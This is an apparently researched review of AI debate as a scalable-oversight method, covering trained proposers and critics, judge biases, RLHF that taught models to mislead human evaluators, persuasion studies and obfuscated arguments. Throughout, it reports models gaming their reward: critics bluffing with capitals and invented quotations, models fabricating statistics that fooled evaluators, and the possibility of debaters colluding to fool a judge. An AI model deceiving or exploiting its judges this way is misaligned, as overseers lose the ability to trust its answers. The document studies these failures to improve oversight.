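In the experiments, the proposer did much better on training problems than on test problems when its reward came from correct answers. The difference was much smaller when the reward came from the judge, which suggests that training with the judge did not teach the proposer tricks that worked only on the training problems.

When the researchers then used only a fifth of the problems, training on correct answers led to faster progress on those problems but worse results on new ones, because the model overfit. The smaller set did less harm to the proposer's ability to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a judge may make the same exploitable mistakes on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to particular questions. For example, a confident tone can help persuade the judge in both geometry and algebra.

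This adds to the worry that best-of-N experiments miss habits that a model carries over from one question to others. If the explanation is right, even a few questions on which persuasion earns more reward than correctness could change how a model answers all the others.

### When critics could write as much as they liked

The researchers first trained the critic without a word limit. Its critiques became much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. One likely reason is that when the critic wins every vote, the proposer's reward is close to zero whether its solution is correct or wrong, so it has nothing to learn from.

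The critic has an advantage because it writes second and can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive whatever attack comes. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current judges and debate formats, debate training will by default teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy, so the exact limit does not seem to matter within that range. But the limits did not make the critic honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. This happened whether the researchers prompted the critic to confirm correct solutions or to argue against the proposer regardless, because the reward was the same. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate, although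 the proposer remained accurate.

In a blog post on the experiments, Kenton and colleagues argued that a dishonest critic is acceptable in principle as long as the proposer ends up giving correct answers, because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compared the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case regardless of the truth.

But they also admitted that their critic fell short of this ideal. It pointed out real mistakes, but it also wrote in capitals and insisted that the judge had to reject a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. A word limit curbs this behaviour, but a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain. The limit might therefore stop a critic from reporting the mistakes that a weak judge would miss.

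### A weaker judge and an added rebuttal

The researchers expected a judge that could not solve the problems itself to depend more on the debate. To test this, they switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. In training without a critic, the proposer exploited this weaker judge faster. Adding a critic improved both the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy, and letting the proposer rebut the critic improved them further. Preliminary experiments with the standard judge had found no benefit from a rebuttal.

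The weakened judge with the rebuttal started with a lower MCC than the standard judge without one, but its MCC fell at about the same rate. The proposers in the two set-ups reached nearly the same accuracy. The researchers suggested that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start, although learning was slower with a worse judge.

This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues, who found that rebuttals neither helped nor harmed judges' verdicts in debates between untrained players. But rebuttals can also help during training. A critic may earn less reward for an unfounded accusation when the proposer can answer it, and the proposer's reward is more accurate when its correct solutions survive criticism more often.

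The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. Against the weakened judge, critics that faced no rebuttal mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The judge was easily swayed. Their valid criticisms were nearly always about copying errors. A program that checks quotations, like the one in the QuALITY debates, could catch invented quotations but not false claims about the mathematics.

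Adding a rebuttal did not stop the bluffing, and the proposer answered it with capitals, bold text and accusations of its own. However, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the proposer's first solutions improved. The researchers saw this as tentative support for longer debates, but said the players' later turns were not what they had hoped for.

### Players told to mislead

In another test, the prompt told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer, while the reward stayed the same. At first, the proposer complied, though often clumsily, by jumping to answers its own working did not support. In one case it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By late in training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with the ordinary prompt, both with and without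 a critic.

This is probably because it was easier to win votes with a correct solution than with a convincing wrong one. Without a critic, however, the proposer that had faced the weakened judge exploited it once it had learned to ignore the prompt. A critic largely prevented this.

The researchers also told the critic to always argue for the wrong verdict, attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. With the weakened judge, this critic invented arithmetic errors. Training did not stop this because the critic gained votes by getting correct solutions rejected, though it lost votes by defending wrong ones. Half of the instruction therefore matched what it was already learning to do. As a result, the judge's MCC was worse than with an ordinary critic, but the proposer's accuracy was about the same.

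The researchers said this is a mild test because a model that follows a prompt may drop the behaviour more easily than one that has learned to deceive. The test also involved no cooperation between the players. Kenton and colleagues warned that two already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, and that debate gives an accurate reward only if both try as hard as they can to win.

### Other attempts to protect the judge

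The researchers also tried to make the judge harder to fool without a critic, by showing it two solutions to the same problem and rewarding the one it preferred. They hoped that a correct solution would expose the faults of a wrong one. The proposer exploited this judge faster than the ordinary one, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness.

They also made the proposer write in short, numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. They suspected that the model was putting effort into the format that would otherwise have gone into the mathematics.

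Debates in which the judge could declare a draw did no better than training without a critic, and neither did debates with a critic that never learned. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. But Arcadia Alignment found no detectable benefit from selecting stronger critiques in its nested best-of-N experiments. Both results can be right, since a proposer that trains against one fixed critic for thousands of problems has time to learn which mistakes the critic misses, while a proposer choosing the best of at most 20 solutions does not. Kenton and colleagues' evidence, however, comes from preliminary experiments for which they published no figures.

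### A critic rewarded for the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main experiments. To find out whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, the researchers kept the solutions fixed and trained critics using the correct answers. One critic, rewarded for giving the right verdict on a solution, learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, so the model could tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

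Another critic earned a reward only when the judge reached the right verdict after reading its critique. This critic improved slowly, and the researchers suggested that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely. The rewards in the two tests measure different things, so their curves do not show exactly how much harder the second task was.

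A critic that recognises a mistake may therefore be unable to convince a weaker judge of it. A critic in an ordinary debate can raise its reward by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, and it learned to do so quickly when it had no word limit. This casts some doubt on the hope that truth has the advantage in a debate. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the critic rewarded for the truth also had to persuade the judge to accept correct solutions, while the ordinary critic always argued for rejection.

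### A similar experiment in which the critic exploited the judge

Wells et al. (2026) trained a proposer and a critic at about the same time with a very similar design, using problems from the MATH benchmark. The players were Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer became more accurate, and with the weak judge it improved more with a critic than without one. But in four-turn debates, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on.

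The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then called it wrong in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when Qwen3-30B-A3B itself was the judge.

Kenton and colleagues explained the difference mainly by the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and was also good at judging solutions to them. If nine solutions in ten are correct, an honest critic can win at most one debate in ten, so nearly all the votes it could still gain come from persuading the judge to reject correct solutions. In the DeepMind experiments, about one solution in four was still wrong at the peak. That critic had more real mistakes to find, but most solutions were still correct, so it had a weaker incentive to mislead, though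 still some.

Wells et al. limited each piece of reasoning or argument to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues regarded this as an artificial handicap. Some of the proposer's gain could have come from learning to reason briefly instead of learning mathematics. The critic also had little space to check a solution before attacking it, which would have made emphatic language a relatively easy way to win. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and updated all the model's weights.

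These explanations are reasonable, but they leave out the DeepMind team's experience. Its critic exploited the judge on harder problems, with a stronger model and unlimited private reasoning, until the researchers limited its word count. A critique of 768 tokens can run to more than 500 words, several times the longest limit that Kenton and colleagues tested. The order of turns also differed, with the critic speaking last in the four-turn debates and the proposer speaking last in DeepMind's longer debates. The judge's strength also seems to matter, since DeepMind's critics bluffed more against the weakened judge even with a word limit.

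Both studies found that a proposer can become more accurate while its critic is misleading the judge. Even if the critic lowers every solution's chances, the proposer still has an incentive to be correct as long as correct solutions win more votes than wrong ones. The results differ more for training without a critic. Accuracy peaked and then fell in the DeepMind runs, but it rose throughout in the Wells et al. runs, so the latter could not show a critic preventing a decline.

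Repeating the Wells et al. experiment with a 100-word limit and no other changes would help show why the judge rejected correct solutions. If the judge stopped rejecting them, the length of the critiques was probably the main cause. Otherwise, the easy problems, the short reasoning or the weak judge would be more likely causes.

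## How rewarding persuasion can reward misleading rhetoric

In the reinforcement learning experiments, critics won votes both by pointing out real mistakes and by bluffing in capital letters. If a judge responds to both tactics, training a debater to win can make it more informative and more misleading at the same time. The judge's accuracy then depends on which side gains more.

### Evidence and appeal in the judge's score

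Suppose the judge's score for an argument is the sum of two parts. One is evidence, which tends to be stronger for the correct answer. The other is appeal, such as a confident tone or fluent writing, which can accompany any answer. Best-of-N sampling sees only the total, so it raises each part according to how much that part varies between arguments. If both follow normal distributions, the share of the improvement that comes from evidence is

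(σₑ² + c) / (σₑ² + σₐ² + 2c)

Here σₑ² and σₐ² are the variances of evidence and appeal. Their covariance, c, is negative if arguments with more appeal tend to contain less evidence.

If evidence has a standard deviation of 1, appeal has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are unrelated, evidence's share is one fifth. The best of 16 arguments will score about 3.95 points above average, but only 0.79 of those points come from evidence. The chosen argument still has more evidence than a typical one, so selecting on a flawed score can help. But when space is short, appeal may replace evidence. If c falls below −1 in this example, the share becomes negative, and choosing the highest-scoring argument reduces the average amount of evidence.

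The effect on the judge also depends on what the opponent does. In an invented debate, the correct side has 2 points of evidence and the wrong side has 1. The judge picks the correct side with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the correct side's lead, so a lead of one point gives 73%. Both debaters then learn one of three tactics:

- A confident tone adds 1 point to either side.
- Tidying up contradictions adds 0.5 to the correct side and 1.5 to the wrong side, which had more contradictions to begin with.
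- Replacing quotations with bold assertions costs a debater three quarters of its evidence but adds 2 points of appeal.

The last column of the table gives the win rate, averaged over both assignments, against a debater that has not learned the tactic.

| Tactic | Correct side's score | Wrong side's score | Judge accuracy (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 73 | 50 |
| Confident tone | 3 | 2 | 73 | 69 |
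| Tidying up contradictions | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 72 |
| Assertions for quotations | 2.5 | 2.25 | 56 | 69 |

A confident tone helps both sides equally, so its effect cancels out. Removing contradictions also removes the clues that exposed the wrong side, which leaves the judge guessing. Replacing quotations makes both sides equally more appealing, but it obscures the difference in their evidence. Each debater scores higher by replacing quotations whatever the opponent does, so neither has a reason to stop.

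A developer without an answer key would see only the win rates, which make all three tactics look like progress and the most harmful one look best.

Without an opponent, even the confident tone makes the judge less accurate. Suppose the judge uses the same formula to compare a single consultant's score with a fixed standard of 1.5. The judge is right 62% of the time at first, 60% after the tone adds 1 point, and 52% if it adds 3. Accuracy falls because correct and incorrect consultants both end up well above the standard. Judges also became less accurate when Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive.

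### Whether cheap tactics cancel out

Arnesen and colleagues made an argument that also applies to the confident tone in the example. If repetition or baseless claims persuade the judge equally well whether a debater is right or wrong, rewarding these tactics should not make the judge more accurate. In their experiment, the judge's accuracy rose by four points, so by this reasoning the debaters must also have learned something that helps the correct side more.

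The argument is sound if a tactic helps both sides equally and does not take up space that a debater would otherwise have given to evidence, but that is a demanding assumption. The trained debaters quoted more of the story, so they were apparently not sacrificing evidence. Their success with a second judge also makes it less likely that they had learned tricks specific to the first.

Neither result shows that any particular tactic helped both sides equally. The quotation figures average the results for debaters with correct and incorrect answers, and the two judges were both OpenAI models, which may share weaknesses. Khan and colleagues also found that candidate arguments varied more in persuasiveness when they defended the wrong answer, which leaves more room for improvement on that side. Researchers could test directly whether a tactic helps both sides equally by adding the same repeated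 claim or confident phrase to finished speeches on both sides and measuring how much each side gains.

The four-point rise is also a net effect. Debaters may have learned some tactics that favored the wrong answer, with better quotations more than making up for them. On a task with less evidence to quote, those tactics could outweigh the better quotations.

### Training on people's approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would teach a model to deceive people without anyone asking it to. In RLHF, a model learns from a reward that imitates people's ratings. Nobody argued against the model in this experiment.

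On QuALITY questions, a 7-billion-parameter model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Unlike the judges in most QuALITY debates, they could look at the passage. One version of the reward came from verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected, and another came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies.

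Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check them. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. In a pilot, students wrote only two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

The table shows how people's judgments changed after training. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after.

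| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts before (%) | Wrong verdicts after (%) | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, earlier verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

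People approved of the models more often, but the models' correctness barely improved. When the reward was based on earlier verdicts, people ended up less accurate than chance. Carelessness does not explain this, because they used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Rewarding correct answers instead made the model more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward more than reinforcement learning itself.

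Flaws in the original QuALITY model's arguments were often easy to spot because the model switched from one answer to the other or invented evidence unrelated to the question. The trained model argued more consistently, picked passages selectively and invented more plausible evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

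The trained model also wrote programs with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

These results are evidence against the assumption that persuasive tactics help both sides equally. Consistency is a good quality in an argument, but if arguments for correct answers were already fairly consistent, teaching debaters to be consistent mainly helps arguments for wrong answers. A judge who had treated contradictions as a warning sign would then lose that sign.

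The models are old and small, and people with more time might have caught more mistakes. But a better judge doesn't completely solve the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that models trained against judges that reason before scoring can score highly by deceiving other judges too.

### Choosing the replies that change people's minds

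Human approval is only a rough measure of persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in opinion directly, in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue before and after a conversation in which a model argued for an assigned position. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

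Some models used a form of best-of-N. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuader generated 12 candidate replies in one experiment or 20 in another, and this reward model selected the one with the largest predicted change. It did the same job as the preference model in a QuALITY debate, but was trained on people's actual changes of opinion instead of a language model's prediction of the winner.

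With two open-weight Llama models, selection moved opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points without significantly increasing persuasion.

Selection improved commercial models such as GPT-4.5 less, adding an average of 0.63 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that these models' replies were more alike, which gave the reward model fewer distinct options. Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debaters also gained little from extra candidates.

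Much of the persuasion seems to have come from the number of factual claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any of the seven other prompts did, including prompts to tell stories or make moral appeals. But the same instruction reduced the share of accurate claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. Another model rated the claims using web searches, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings.

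In the most persuasive conditions, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Participants in the most persuasive conditions therefore got more inaccurate claims per conversation (about 6.6, compared with 0.9), but also more accurate ones (about 15.5, compared with 4.7).

The inaccurate claims may have been a by-product of this volume and not a cause of the persuasion. A Llama model told to make up information changed opinions no more than one told to use facts. This was a weak test, however, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than accurate ones once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccurate claims can still mislead listeners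 even if they are only a by-product. If listeners respond to the number of claims and cannot check them during the conversation, a persuader gains nothing by leaving out the doubtful ones.

The experiments cannot show how often people reached the right conclusion, because they measured whether the claims were true and most of the political questions had no agreed answer. They show that a reward model can learn what convinces people and still select less accurate replies. Models can now be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI changed people's opinions more than a group of elite competitive debaters that included four world champions did.

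### A model that ranks its own arguments

A developer could try to avoid the problem by rewarding good arguments instead of successful ones. *Consistency Is Not Validity* tested this idea by training a model on its own ranking of eight moral arguments. The model ranked them on logic, rhetoric and response to other views, using criteria from research on argumentation.

Before training, the researchers compared the model's preferences between arguments with people's. When the order of the two arguments did not change its preference, the model agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time, almost as often as a much larger model did. The reward was therefore a reasonable measure of what people consider a good argument.

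Training made the model use "must" and "should" more often and connectives such as "because" and "even if" less often. Arguments with more words of obligation tended to rank higher, so the model was at least partly learning to write the kind of argument it ranked highly. The researchers then tested its moral judgment on new material.

| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
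| Accepts the user's description of a situation without question | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgment did not improve. The researchers suggested that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts does so in the easiest way, by accepting the premises in the prompt. The model's rhetoric was misleading because it sounded settled, and because people often take consistency as a sign of sound judgment.

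The effects on judgment are small and come from a small model trained once in each configuration, but the same pattern appeared in two variants of the training. The study also shows that ranking arguments against each other is not enough to make a debate, because none of the eight arguments could be written in reply to another, and nobody had an incentive to point out a false premise.

### False arguments whose flaw neither side can find

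In all these cases, a well-informed opponent could in principle have told the judge what was wrong, but with some false arguments even that isn't possible. Barnes and Christiano described such arguments in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates in which people argued about physics problems. They had found rules to deal with several simpler forms of evasion but had no fix for these, which they called obfuscated arguments.

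An obfuscated argument is long, supports a false conclusion and depends on a few flawed steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are flawed. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater can also say about a long argument that is correct.

The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of smaller primes. The honest debater can show this with a mathematical test that does not reveal the factors. The dishonest debater claims that there are no prime factors below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number, which is far too hard in practice.

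Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. In the physics debates, they could find no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments.

Spot checks do little to protect a judge from long arguments in which every step has to hold. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge checks 10 at random. The flawed argument will pass 99% of the time, and a correct one will always pass, so a judge who started out undecided would be only about 50.3% sure that an argument was sound after it passed. If the argument could fail only when 200 of its steps were wrong, the same 10 checks would find a mistake 89% of the time.

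A debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is to build such an argument. In a method Barnes and Christiano described, the debater chooses a related claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It makes sure the claim would support its answer, assumes the claim is true, and repeats. If the answer is false, the debater soon has many plausible false claims to build on. Training on wins could unintentionally reward this method.

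This directly challenges Irving and colleagues' hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. It also differs from the problem of appeal, because a judge who completely ignored tone, length and confidence would still face an argument in which almost every step is true.

One response is to make each debater write out its whole argument in advance, so that the opponent can look for contradictions. This works only if the argument is short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may be able to do a calculation but unable to explain it fully in steps a person can judge, because the explanation would be too long. Debaters would then have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, so a flaw in an unexplored part can go unnoticed.

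An experienced physicist might sense that an argument's approach is suspicious, but that instinct comes from solving many problems and may be impossible to justify step by step to a layperson. The evidence that such arguments are common comes from a few human debates on one subject, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

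*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a format in which the honest side does not have to locate the mistake. One player, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the players repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough to check.

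In the argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden mistake, the estimator can give every step a 99.9% chance of being true while still maintaining that the conclusion is false. To win, the prover would have to find a step where that estimate is clearly wrong, but it doesn't know where the mistake is either. The estimates only need to be good enough that the prover, with its limited computing power, cannot tell them from the truth. The proposal borrows this idea, called computational indistinguishability, from cryptography.

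If the estimator gives a low probability to a step that an honest prover can prove, the prover can choose that step and show that the estimate was wrong. A dishonest estimator therefore cannot reject a good argument by giving one of its steps a low probability.

But it might express a little doubt about all of them. If an argument depends on 1,000 independent steps, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99.9% reduces the chance that they all hold to about 37%. The prover can correct only a tiny error at any one step. The theory therefore assumes that honest arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of their parts do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

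*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) explains that two other assumptions matter. It must be possible to break the correct claim into parts that the judge can verify in a manageable number of stages, and the estimator must respond to the prover's strategy about as well as possible.

Stability may be the hardest condition to meet. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, two honest arguments had each reached about 30 steps with less than half written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on the final points. If many important questions have only fragile arguments like these, the new format offers no guarantee for those questions.

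Training may not produce the required behavior either. Guan and Hou trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on QuALITY questions. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors. The estimator showed no lasting improvement, and the prover hardly changed during training. The prover's smaller claims were often unrelated to the claim they were meant to support.

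Guan and Hou said this does not refute the theory and attributed it to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. Their experiment can't separate that explanation from simpler ones, such as small models (1 to 8 billion parameters), shallow debates and noisy rewards. They also did not measure obfuscation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the format prevents it in practice.

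### Which risks an opponent reduces

An opponent helps most when it can find a falsehood and the judge can check it. Examples include the invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' experiment and passages quoted out of context, since an opponent with the same text can quote what surrounds them. An opponent can also match a confident tone, which makes the tone less useful when both debaters are equally good at it.

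An opponent helps less when a debater makes a large number of claims. If a debater makes 22 claims and six or seven are false, its opponent has to choose between correcting them and presenting its own case, because a correction often takes more words than the original claim. The opponent could respond with many claims of its own, but then the judge would have even more to check.

False premises, such as a misleading description of a situation, may also survive when both assigned answers depend on them, because neither debater has a reason to question them. Having an opponent does not stop debaters from replacing evidence with rhetoric, since both may gain from it. The opponent can even be the source of the misleading rhetoric, as the bluffing critics were.

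Obfuscated arguments are the hardest case because an equally capable opponent cannot find the flaw. Making both debaters stronger may not help, since a stronger debater can also construct longer arguments. Prover-estimator debate would remove the need to find the flaw, but it works only for questions with stable arguments, and only if developers can train models to play it well.

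## Judge biases and the debate rules meant to contain them

A model judge can respond to things unrelated to which answer is right, such as an argument's length or which one comes first. Khan and colleagues found that their judges preferred longer arguments, favoured one position over the other, were too confident, and believed quotations that the prompt told them to distrust. Several rules of the QuALITY debates are meant to contain these biases. The judges date from 2023, and newer models have largely lost some of the biases but not others.

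### Long arguments and word limits

Khan and colleagues measured the judge's preference for length with a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words. Ratings rose clearly with length. The researchers attributed this to the judge's bias, but longer arguments also have room for more evidence, and the tournament could not separate these explanations. Because of this bias, they rejected drafts that were too short or too long. They allowed a range of lengths because models miss their targets, and Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words too many.

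The length limit seems to make judging harder for some judges. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge, and 38% saw no difference.

A cleaner way to test for length bias is to pad an answer with redundant sentences without changing its content. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) did this with pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. Five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, often stopped choosing the better answer once it was padded. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges and found almost no link between an answer's extra length and the verdict, with correlations below 0.011.

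Small models are still easier to sway. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) padded the worse of two answers and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. Qwen3-4B, a small model, kept its verdict 73.9% of the time when it answered directly and 83.5% when it reasoned first.

These tests may also understate what a trained debater can exploit. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a correlation of only 0.001. But when Kenton and colleagues trained critics without a word limit against a smaller relative of that model, the critics learned to win by writing at length. The models and tasks differ, but training can find whatever kind of long text works on a judge, not only padding.

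### Judging both orders

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges sometimes changed their verdicts when the two answers and their arguments swapped places. This position bias was strongest in GPT-3.5-Turbo. In debates, GPT-4-Turbo's was about as small as that of human judges.

To correct for this, the judge reads each debate in both orders and both verdicts count, so a judge that always picks answer A scores exactly 50%. This doubles the judging but not the debating. The debaters' prompts never mention the letters A and B or the opponent's name, so a program can swap the labels in a finished transcript. If a human judge asks questions, the debate has to run twice, because people address debaters by name or letter.

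Counting both verdicts corrects the measured accuracy but doesn't determine which answer to accept when the verdicts conflict. If the judge gives probabilities, averaging them can resolve the conflict. For example, if the judge gives an answer an 82% chance of being correct when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, the average is 60%, so that answer is accepted.

Averaging is less useful when the judge is almost certain of two opposite verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo was less confident on average in verdicts that reversed, as one would expect if these were close calls. But in a quarter of cases (apparently a quarter of the reversals, though the paper's wording is ambiguous), its verdict reversed while its confidence stayed above 98%, so the two verdicts average to about 50%.

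Position bias is much smaller in the strongest models than it used to be. Lukassen and colleagues measured how often verdicts changed after a swap, then subtracted how often they changed when the same prompt was resent. The difference was at most 6 in 100 for the five judges from 2026, compared with 21 and 37 for two older OpenAI models.

Position bias varied much more across the wider set of judges that Norman and colleagues tested. Each pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Qwen 3 8B picked one position about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B was also one of the most repeatable judges, with a reliability of 0.992 when it judged the same items again, so a test that only repeated judgements in the same order would have made it look excellent.

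The bias also tends to grow with difficulty. The median judge reversed about 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of conversations rated by preference, and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set whose questions have correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed a smaller share on JudgeBench. The trend matters for debate because researchers deliberately pair weak judges with questions that are hard for them. The audit tested the models with reasoning switched off, which may have made the problem look worse. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiments, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's consistency after a swap from 83.4% to 91.3%, but took about 1.8 times the computation.

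### Confidence that says little about accuracy

If a judge's confidence predicted its accuracy, developers could discard its low-confidence verdicts. This worked well with human judges, but not with GPT-4-Turbo. Even when Khan and colleagues kept only GPT-4-Turbo's most confident verdicts, accuracy was not high, especially in consultancy. Debate still led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy at every level of confidence.

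No rule of the debate format directly addresses overconfidence. Some developers count repeated votes instead of using the judge's stated confidence, and Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on people's confidence ratings. A newer option is a typed decision model, which gives a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these. Irrelevant changes to the prompt reversed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% of those above 0.9, so low confidence was a useful warning for most biases. But an emotional tone, or an invented citation attached to the better answer, also reversed confident verdicts, and the models with better calibrated probabilities were no less biased.

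A bias can also move the probability without changing the verdict. For position, tone, citations and claims about what most people believe, the typical decision model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts. These shifts matter for best-of-N sampling, which ranks arguments by such probabilities. Position bias should do little harm there, because all of a debater's candidates occupy the same position. Tone varies between candidates, so it can determine which argument reaches the judge.

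### Checking quotations

With the first prompts that Khan and colleagues wrote, the judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. They showed this by altering finished debates on 150 questions, either relabelling one side's verified quotations as unverified or removing the quotation marks that the checking program relies on. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they altered.

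They then explained the labels more explicitly and told the judge to consider them while reasoning. Accuracy was then high when the incorrect debater's quotations were labelled unverified and low when the correct debater's were. The judge had learned to penalise unverified evidence, even from honest debaters. The program ignores punctuation and capitals but otherwise accepts only exact matches, so a correct debater who drops one word from a real sentence gets the same label as a debater who invents the sentence.

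Exact matching also lets some misleading quotations through, because it confirms that the words are in the story but not that they mean what the debater claims. If a story contains the sentence "Nobody believed that Marsh had taken the money," a debater can quote "Marsh had taken the money" and receive a verified label. The check also doesn't detect whether the speaker is lying or whether a later chapter contradicts the passage. And because the program ignores punctuation, it could verify a phrase that joins the end of one sentence to the start of the next.

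Selective quotation caused most of the wrong verdicts in the consultancy trial with people, where the consultant could support a false answer using only genuine passages. In a debate, the opponent can quote the rest of the sentence or the later chapter, but only if it notices the omission and has enough words left. The quotation check therefore cannot replace the opponent.

### Quotations without arguments

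To measure how much the quotations mattered, Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies in three versions, which allowed experts to use only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was both the judge and the expert, with best-of-16 sampling for the expert.

Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because an expert with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was highest with quotations alone, well above the usual combination of the two. Explaining the evidence in their own words therefore helped experts with wrong answers more than experts with right ones. The researchers kept the combined version because it is more natural to read and closer to how people use language models.

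This result fits poorly with the idea of debate as a contest of persuasion, because the judge did best when the debaters could not argue. It may be specific to reading comprehension, where a single passage can settle a question. Showing that a proof is faulty usually requires explaining why a step fails, not just quoting it. Khan and colleagues did not report the same comparison with human judges, although 81% of the judges who answered the survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

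### Taking a majority of several verdicts

A judge that samples its words at random may reach different verdicts on the same debate. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in judging debates by about four percentage points, which removed 19% of its errors, but adding more votes did not help further.

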